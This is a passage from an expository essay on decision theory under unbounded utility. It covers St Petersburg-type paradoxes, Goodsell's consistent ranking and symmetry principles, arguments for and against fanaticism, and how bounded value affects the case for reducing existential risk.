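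The choice involves only finitely many outcomes, so a defender of the ceiling can't blame the strange result on infinity. A higher ceiling would make *n* larger, perhaps larger than any population we will ever deal with, but there would still be such a case.

Russell and Isaacs say they are "not sure what to think". Methuselah's preferences seem innocent, yet they would lead him to trade any finite lifespan for a gamble that is certain to give him a finite lifespan. Russell and Isaacs worry that if we dismiss such bad choices, we may lose the case for orthodox decision theory in finite cases too. Still, they think it reasonable to doubt both the Countable Sure Thing Principle and Countable Independence, given what these principles imply about large numbers.

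### One unit better in every case

In *Decision theory unbound* (*Noûs*, 2024), Goodsell set out to show that unbounded utility in ethics is compatible with a desirable decision theory if we give up the countable principle. He starts with a version of the paradox in which both gambles depend on the same endless series of fair coin tosses, with prizes in units of utility. The first-toss gamble pays 2^n if the first tails comes on toss *n*. The second-toss gamble follows the same rule, except that toss 2 is counted as the first. Both gambles have the same prizes with the same probabilities, so they seem equally good.

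Now suppose you learn how many tosses it took to get tails, counting from toss 2. You then know what the second-toss gamble pays, but the first-toss gamble still depends on toss 1. It pays 2 if that toss was tails, and otherwise twice as much as the second-toss gamble.

| Tosses to get tails, counting from toss 2 | Second-toss gamble pays | First-toss gamble pays | Average for the first-toss gamble |
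|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 or 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 or 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 or 16 | 9 |
| *n* | 2^n | 2 or 2^(n+1) | 2^n + 1 |

Whatever you learn, the first-toss gamble is better by exactly one unit, so by the countable principle it is better overall. In this version, each comparison is between a sure amount and a gamble with two outcomes. This removes a possible excuse for Lin. On the doorstep she had to compare a known sum with an unresolved St Petersburg ticket, and someone might say that no one knows how to value one.

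Goodsell derives the contradiction from seven assumptions. Four come from Savage: transitivity, completeness, the finite Sure Thing Principle, and the assumption that every way of assigning outcomes to sequences of tosses is an available gamble. The other three are unbounded utility, the countable principle, and the rule that gambles with the same probabilities of equally good outcomes are equally good.

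Some philosophers would reject this last rule, or completeness, for gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Goodsell therefore restricts both to gambles with finitely many outcomes, and adds a third St Petersburg gamble that depends on a new series of coins. To compare it with the first-toss gamble, he divides the cases by how many tosses the slower series takes to produce tails. If it takes three, for example, each gamble has the same chances of paying 2, 4 or 8, so they are equally good. The same is true for every other number of tosses, so by the countable principle the two gambles are equally good overall. Similar reasoning makes the new gamble equal to the second-toss gamble. But the first-toss gamble is better than the second-toss gamble, so the contradiction returns.

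### A consistent theory for Lin

Goodsell's theory drops the countable principle and keeps all the other assumptions. It adds a stronger rule about probabilities, Stochastic Dominance. Under this rule, one gamble is at least as good as another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something better than that outcome. If the chance is also higher for some outcome, the gamble is strictly better. The theory implies ordinary dominance, and it ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes by expected utility.

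To prove that these principles are consistent, Goodsell constructs a ranking that satisfies them. He puts a temporary cap on utility, so that anything above *t* counts as *t* and anything below −*t* counts as −*t*. Every gamble then has a finite expected utility. One gamble ranks at least as high as another if its capped expectation is at least as high for every large enough cap. With a cap of 1,024, for example, the St Petersburg gamble has an expectation of 11, and a version with one extra unit in every prize has an expectation of about 11.998. The improved version also has the higher expectation at every higher cap.

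The ranking of some pairs of gambles may keep reversing as the cap rises. To rank these pairs as well, Goodsell uses an ultrafilter, a device from set theory that specifies which sets of caps count as decisive. In his proof, he turns the capped expectations into hyperreal numbers, which Ord also uses in *Evaluating the Infinite*. Goodsell uses them only to compare gambles, and every outcome still has an ordinary finite utility. The St Petersburg gamble still ranks above every outcome, so no outcome is exactly as good as it.

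Lin's preferences fit this ranking. Before the trip to Long Beach, B plus $50 ranks above A at every large cap. Once she knows that B is worth $16, she compares A with $116, and A's capped expectation exceeds $116 for every cap above 2^115 dollars. The proof shows that her preferences are consistent. It also shows that people who reject the countable principle can keep dominance between gambles. Goodsell thinks Arntzenius and colleagues overreacted if they meant to give up dominance in infinite cases as well.

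But Russell and Isaacs objected that Lin spends $50 for nothing and would rather not know what B pays, and a consistent ranking can still lead her to do both. Goodsell's theory leaves open whether she should follow the ranking afresh on the doorstep or stick to her original plan. He grants that the countable principle captures an "extremely tempting" way of reasoning, but argues that intuitions about infinite gambles are not enough to rule out unbounded utility, which has a good deal of support from ethics. He does not claim to have settled whether to give up the principle or unbounded utility.

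Goodsell concludes that dropping the countable principle also makes standard expected utility theory doubtful even for some gambles with finite expectations. For example, a gamble that pays *n* units with probability 1/2^n has an expected utility of exactly 2, so standard theory ranks it equal to a sure 2. But every cap on its payoffs lowers its expectation slightly, so the ranking in Goodsell's proof puts it below a sure 2. He also constructs a ranking on which the two are equal, so his axioms do not determine how they compare. The natural way to justify adding up infinitely many contributions to a gamble's value is to divide the gamble into infinitely many parts and judge them all at once, as the countable principle allows. The same doubt applies to the squared-error penalties that Savage wanted to allow, since Goodsell's basic axioms alone do not justify ranking them by their average.

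### Adding symmetry

Goodsell's *Symmetries of Value* (2025) adds principles that fill some of these gaps. A continuity principle restores expected utility theory wherever expectations are defined. One symmetry principle is that adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, should not change which of two gambles is better. Another is that reversing the sign of every utility should reverse the ranking.

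These symmetry principles can give an exact value to a gamble that has no expected utility. The alternating St Petersburg gamble pays (−2)^n with probability 1/2^n, so its expectation would be −1 + 1 − 1 + …, which doesn't converge. Goodsell shows that the gamble is worth exactly −1/2, and a short argument gives the same answer. Half the time the gamble pays −2, and the other half it is equivalent to a copy of itself with every prize multiplied by −2. If the gamble were better than −1/2, the copy would be worse than 1, so the whole gamble would be worse than an even chance of −2 or 1, which averages −1/2. This contradicts the assumption, and the same reasoning shows that the gamble can't be worse than −1/2. The principles also give the Pasadena game a value of the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, and support Colyvan's method of averaging the differences between two gambles. Goodsell proves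 that the principles are consistent with the rest of his theory.

Symmetry also causes trouble for a compromise that keeps the countable principle but exempts improper prospects. The exemption would block the proof that the St Petersburg gamble is better than itself. But it would not cover a gamble that pays 2^n or −2^n, each with probability 1/2^(n+1), for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Reversing every sign leaves this gamble unchanged, so by symmetry it is worth exactly 0 and is not improper. If we pair each gain with the equal loss, every pair averages 0, and the countable principle also gives the gamble a value of 0.

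We can also pair the gain of 4 with the loss of 2, the gain of 8 with the loss of 4, and so on. Each gain is twice as large as the loss it is paired with and half as likely, so these pairs average 0 too. But this leaves the gain of 2 unpaired. Its probability is 1/4, so the whole gamble is worth 1/2 under the countable principle. The compromise therefore fails if utility is unbounded in both directions and the symmetry principles hold.

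A narrower version of the countable principle, limited to gambles with finite expected utilities, avoids the contradiction if we accept expected utility theory for those gambles. But the arguments from regret and free information also apply to Lin's tickets, so a defender of the narrower version has to explain why those arguments fail for the tickets.

### Denying that the gambles exist

Frank Hong and Martin Smith keep unbounded utility but deny that anyone ever faces a St Petersburg gamble. As Goodsell reports their view, whatever a person knows has probability 1 for her, and she always knows some upper and lower limit on the utility her options might yield. She may know, for example, that a fair coin will not land heads 100 times in a row. A prize above 2^100 then has probability exactly zero for her. With finitely many prizes left, the gamble has a finite expectation and Lin's problems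 do not arise.

Goodsell doubts that knowledge works this way. Someone may already know that a run of 100 heads won't happen, but seeing tails on the third toss surely makes her more certain of it. He also describes a dart thrown, apparently at random, at a board. If there were only finitely many points where it had any chance of landing, then under decision theory you should risk everything to win a chocolate bar by betting that it will hit one of them. If that is absurd, we can divide the board into infinitely many regions, each with positive probability, and offer a prize for each one, with a utility of 1 divided by the region's probability. Each region then adds 1 to the expected utility, so the sum is infinite again. Hong and Smith would have to show that no one could be offered this gamble. Goodsell sees no reason why your knowledge of where a dart will land should limit the gambles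 other people can offer on it.

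## Pascalian reasoning, fanaticism and the case for reducing existential risk

Defenders of unbounded value are usually thinking about the ethics of large populations. If every additional happy life adds the same value, however many there already are, a small chance of an enormous population can outweigh a great deal of certain good. The extreme form of this reasoning is fanaticism, the view that for any finite good and any positive probability, there is a larger finite good such that getting it with that probability is better than getting the first good for certain.

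Russell and Isaacs distrust intuitions about large numbers, and point to an experiment in which one group would pay as much to save 2,000 birds as another would to save 20,000. Their principles conflict with fanaticism, but the conflict does not depend on the intuition that long shots are foolish.

### A coin toss is enough

The conflict arises even without tiny probabilities. Given any good x₁, such as one life saved, fanaticism implies that there is a finite good x₂ such that a 1/2 chance of x₂, and otherwise the baseline, is better than x₁ for sure. So x₂ is at least twice as good as x₁. Applying fanaticism to x₂ gives an x₃ at least twice as good as x₂, and so on without end. Limitedness forbids such a sequence. Since Countable Independence implies Limitedness, anyone who accepts it must reject fanaticism.

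Accepting all these coin tosses also commits a person to accepting long shots. An even chance of x₃ is better than x₂, so by ordinary Independence a 1/4 chance of x₃ is better than a 1/2 chance of x₂, which is better than x₁. After twenty steps the chance is below one in a million. Someone who dislikes long shots but keeps Independence and transitivity has to refuse one of the coin tosses, however good its prize.

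### The mugger and the wager

In "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), Nick Bostrom imagined a mugger who asks for a man's wallet and promises him an enormous but finite reward later. When the man doubts him, the mugger raises the offer. If the man is a fanatic and gives every promise at least some fixed positive chance of being true, a large enough offer will persuade him.

Limited preferences protect the mugger's victim if the chance that the mugger will keep his promise is small enough. Russell and Isaacs note that Limitedness sets a maximum on finite ratios of value, so for some number M, no prize is more than M times as good as keeping the wallet unless it is infinitely better. Once the chance falls below 1/M, the mugger gains nothing by raising a finite offer. But the theorem doesn't determine the size of M. It could be a thousand or 10^100, so a victim with Limited preferences might still give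 up his wallet at terrible odds.

Limitedness does not block Pascal's own wager, which requires only one infinitely good outcome, salvation. A person can rank any chance of salvation above every worldly good, just as Maggie ranks any chance of the aquarium above the park, and still satisfy Countable Independence. Such a person can refuse every mugger who offers finite riches but accept one who offers salvation.

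Fanatics are open to both, for reasons Beckstead and Thomas (2023) give in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A fanatic about years of happy life prefers a tiny chance of some very long finite life to a century for sure. Living forever is better still, so he must also prefer the same tiny chance of living forever to the century. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible, and must divide their resources between building a utopia and searching for a way to achieve it. If these descendants rank any chance of infinite value first, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search, and continue until they are completely certain that it will fail. Limited preferences don't prevent this either if they include an infinitely good outcome.

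### The devil's tickets

Rejecting fanaticism has problems of its own. In Beckstead and Thomas's main example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10^21.

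The dying person has three options. She can accept all the trades, which they call reckless and which is very close to fanaticism. She can be timid, and at some point refuse a slightly lower probability however much larger the prize becomes. Or she can approve of each trade but not of the whole series, which gives up transitivity.

Countable Independence pushes an agent towards timidity, which can look bad even in ordinary cases. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer changes it so that a win saves 10,000, except that 1% of wins go wrong and save only 999. That seems a clear improvement. After the next change, a win saves 100,000, or 998 if it goes wrong. After a thousand such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. Someone who is timid about these numbers must deny that the final raffle is better than the original,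 although every change seemed to improve it.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* concludes that we should accept gambles with a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. In one of his cases, $2,000 can go to a malaria charity, which would certainly save one life with it, or to research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of one day making infinitely many blissful lives possible, and Wilkinson would fund it. Someone with Limited preferences could agree with him because the prize is infinite, but only a fanatic has to take the same view whenever the prize is finite and large enough.

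Wilkinson's favourite argument for fanaticism is about archaeology. If fanaticism is false, some long shot is no better than a safe option, however large the long shot's finite prize. But you are also uncertain how much good there was in the ancient Indus Valley, which neither option can affect. If that uncertainty is spread widely enough and the prize is large enough, the long shot gives at least as high a chance as the safe option of reaching any given total of value, and a higher chance for some totals, so it is better by Stochastic Dominance. Yet if you spent years on excavations and learned exactly how much good there had been, you would judge the long shot no better, whatever you had found. He thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism.

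### Principles that turn on their users

This complaint resembles the one Russell and Isaacs made about Lin, who also knew that any answer would reverse her preference. In *On two arguments for fanaticism*, Russell (2023) shows that the complaint causes more trouble for Wilkinson than for his opponents. The argument needs the principle that if one option is no better than another given every possible answer to a question, the first is no better overall. This principle is closely related to the Countable Sure Thing Principle, and together with Stochastic Dominance it refutes fanaticism.

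The proof adapts the argument about Lin's two tickets. Given Fanaticism, we can construct a St Petersburg-type gamble X and a gamble Y that has slightly better prizes and is decided by different coins. By Stochastic Dominance, Y is better than X. But Y is no better than X given any particular result of Y, so by Wilkinson's principle it is no better overall, which is a contradiction.

Limiting the principle to finitely many answers removes the contradiction, but the limited principle still supports a kind of fanaticism. With some further assumptions, Russell proves that the ordinary Sure Thing Principle leads to fanaticism about good outcomes, bad outcomes or both, provided that known facts about unaffected people never change a ranking. In his example, *n* happy lives have utility −2^(−n), which never rises above 0. Adding unaffected people multiplies every utility by the same positive number,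 so no ranking changes. But if unhappy lives count as negative values of *n*, ten of them have a utility of −1,024, and there is no lower limit. A tiny risk of enough misery can then outweigh any fixed loss.

Beckstead and Thomas's argument from distant galaxies has the same weakness. They show that timidity implies that the choice between two ways of creating lives here should depend on lives elsewhere that neither option affects, which they find strange. The argument rests on Separability, the general principle that adding the same unaffected prospect to two options never changes which is better. But Separability also fails if value depends only on the number of happy lives and has no limit. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane found the underlying result, and Goodsell turned it into a paradox about welfare.

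In Russell's version, W is a St Petersburg gamble that creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives. X and Y have the same probabilities as W but create one fewer life: 1, 3, 7 and so on. W is therefore better than either. Separability implies that W here and W in a distant galaxy are together better than X here and Y there. The gambles can all depend on the same coins, plus one extra coin, with *w* as the number of lives W creates.

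| Lives created | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2*w* − 1 |
| Y | 2*w* − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2*w* | 2*w* |
| W in both places | 2*w* | 2*w* |

X and Y each still have a 1/2 chance of creating one life, a 1/4 chance of creating three, and so on. But together they always create the same number of lives as W in both places, so they can't be worse than W in both places. Limiting Separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes avoids the paradox and still supports Beckstead and Thomas's argument. Russell asks what could justify the limited principle without also justifying the unrestricted one, and leaves the question open.

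These results weaken one of the main arguments for utilitarianism, which is that a few simple principles lead to maximising expected total welfare. Russell thinks the view is still consistent, but no longer the "bold, austere, and systematic" theory it once seemed. Readers of the online essay *Why I'm a fanatic* discussed a similar worry. On one view, the odd implications come from "weird math" rather than fanaticism. A commenter replied that nearly all the arguments for the finite principles also support the infinite ones. Fanatics can make exceptions for infinite gambles, but doing so undermines their own case.

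The problem comes from how utilitarians treat risk, so they have another way to avoid it. They can still rank outcomes by total welfare but choose between gambles using a bounded function of that total. The welfare of people unaffected by the choice would then sometimes change which gamble is better, which many utilitarians would find hard to accept.

Uncertainty about ethics makes fanaticism harder to avoid. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who divides her confidence among several moral theories, follows expected utility theory, and prefers an option if some of the theories favour it and none opposes it. A theorem of John Harsanyi's implies that her utility is a weighted sum of the theories' utilities. If even one theory is fanatical about a good that the others also value, the sum has no limit, so she must be a fanatic too. To satisfy Countable Independence, she would have to give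 such theories no confidence or combine theories in some other way.

### When the future has an expected value

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. On what Bostrom called his most conservative estimate in 2003, cutting this risk by one in 10^24 would be better than saving 100,000 lives. He multiplies the size of the possible future by the change in its probability, so his reasoning requires the future to have a finite expected value.

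Whether the future has infinite expected value depends on how quickly the probabilities of better futures fall. Suppose the future may have value 2, 4, 8 and so on. If a future of value 2^n has probability 1/2^n, this is the St Petersburg gamble again, and the expected value is infinite. If these same futures instead have probability 1.5 × 0.4^n, the probabilities still sum to one, but the expected value is 1.5 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 6. But a person who thinks there is even a 1% chance that the slower-falling probabilities are correct still gets an infinite expected value.

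If the expected value of survival is infinite, a person with unbounded value faces what Beckstead and Thomas call St Petersburg obsession. She must prefer any positive chance of survival to any finite good for sure, so she would have to give up any finite number of present lives for any reduction in extinction risk, however small. If the expected value is finite, she can compare a chance of survival with a sure finite good in the normal way. Her preferences still violate Countable Independence, but this choice doesn't reveal the violation.

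### One in a hundred million

A simple example with illustrative numbers shows how much a limit on value matters. A donor can either cut the risk of extinction by 10^-8 (one in a hundred million) or save 1,000 people now. Counting from today, there will be 10^16 lives if humanity survives and only 8 × 10^9 if it doesn't.

If value is proportional to the number of lives, cutting the risk is worth 10^-8 × 10^16 = 10^8 lives, which is 100,000 times as good as saving 1,000.

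Suppose that N lives have value N/(N + 10^10), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The small population has a value of about 0.44 and the large one almost 1, so survival adds about 0.56 and cutting the risk is worth about 5.6 × 10^-9. Saving another 1,000 lives adds about 3.1 × 10^-8 if extinction comes and a negligible amount if the large future comes, so it is worth about 3.1 × 10^-8 times the chance of extinction.

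| How value grows | Cutting the risk by 10^-8 | Saving 1,000 people now |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to lives | 10^8 lives | 1,000 lives |
| Bounded | 5.6 × 10^-9 | 3.1 × 10^-8 × chance of extinction |

The two options are equally good when the chance of extinction is about 18%. Below that, cutting the risk is better, and above it, saving the 1,000 is better. The reduction is the same size in both cases, but the 1,000 lives add noticeable value only if extinction happens, so a greater danger weakens the case for reducing it. This seems odd, and Beckstead and Thomas object to bounded value because of a similar case. In a utopia with a long and happy history, bounded value can imply that it is better to help a few people if the history books are false than to help everyone if they are true.

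The answer also depends on how quickly value approaches its limit. If we replace 10^10 in the formula with 10^12, cutting the risk is about ten times as good as saving the 1,000, even if extinction is almost certain. Both formulas satisfy Limitedness, so Russell and Isaacs' theorem doesn't determine which one the donor should use.

A limit on value matters much more in Bostrom's comparison. With the original formula and a 10% chance of extinction, saving 100,000 people is worth about 3 × 10^-7. Cutting the risk by one in 10^24 is worth less than 10^-24, however large the future is. So someone who accepts such a limit can take the gamble at one in a hundred million and refuse Bostrom's. A fanatic could not do this if the future were large enough.

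### A small change in a large risk

The total risk of extinction is different from the chance that one donation prevents it. A donor might think that extinction has a 10% chance and that her donation lowers it by only 10^-8. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that most practical cases are like this. When a donor chooses between giving cash to the poor and reducing the risks from engineered pandemics, nuclear war or AI, survival and extinction both already have substantial probabilities. She can shift those probabilities slightly, rather than create a slim hope of survival where extinction was otherwise certain.

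He thinks we should care about how things turn out, not how much of the difference we make ourselves. On this view, limiting value does not remove the apparent fanaticism. In the example above, a donor with bounded value who estimates extinction risk at 10% would still rather reduce that risk by one in a hundred million than save 1,000 lives for certain.

Tarsney proves that no acceptable theory can avoid every choice of this kind. A general ban on giving up a sure improvement for an arbitrarily small shift in probability from a much worse outcome to a much better one conflicts with three modest assumptions: preferences do not run in circles, a weak dominance principle holds, and for any outcome, a better one and a worse one are possible. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should leave some of these options unranked, which would mean giving up completeness, an assumption Russell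 and Isaacs make.

Many donors acting together may not face tiny probabilities. Suppose a million projects like the one above would together cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and the same money could instead save a billion people now. Under the original bounded formula, the two options are equally good when the chance of extinction is about 19%, almost the same as for a single project. The argument for reducing existential risk can therefore succeed without fanaticism if the money reduces the risk enough and the long future is valuable enough compared with present lives. Both the reduction and the value can be finite.

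The possibility of an infinitely good future would change the comparison again, because raising its probability would take priority over any number of finite lives. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that this might make little practical difference, since a flourishing civilisation would be in the best position to achieve infinite value if that is possible. But it would change the reasons for acting. For example, the main reason to prevent climate change might be to preserve a remote chance of infinite value rather than to spare future generations harm.
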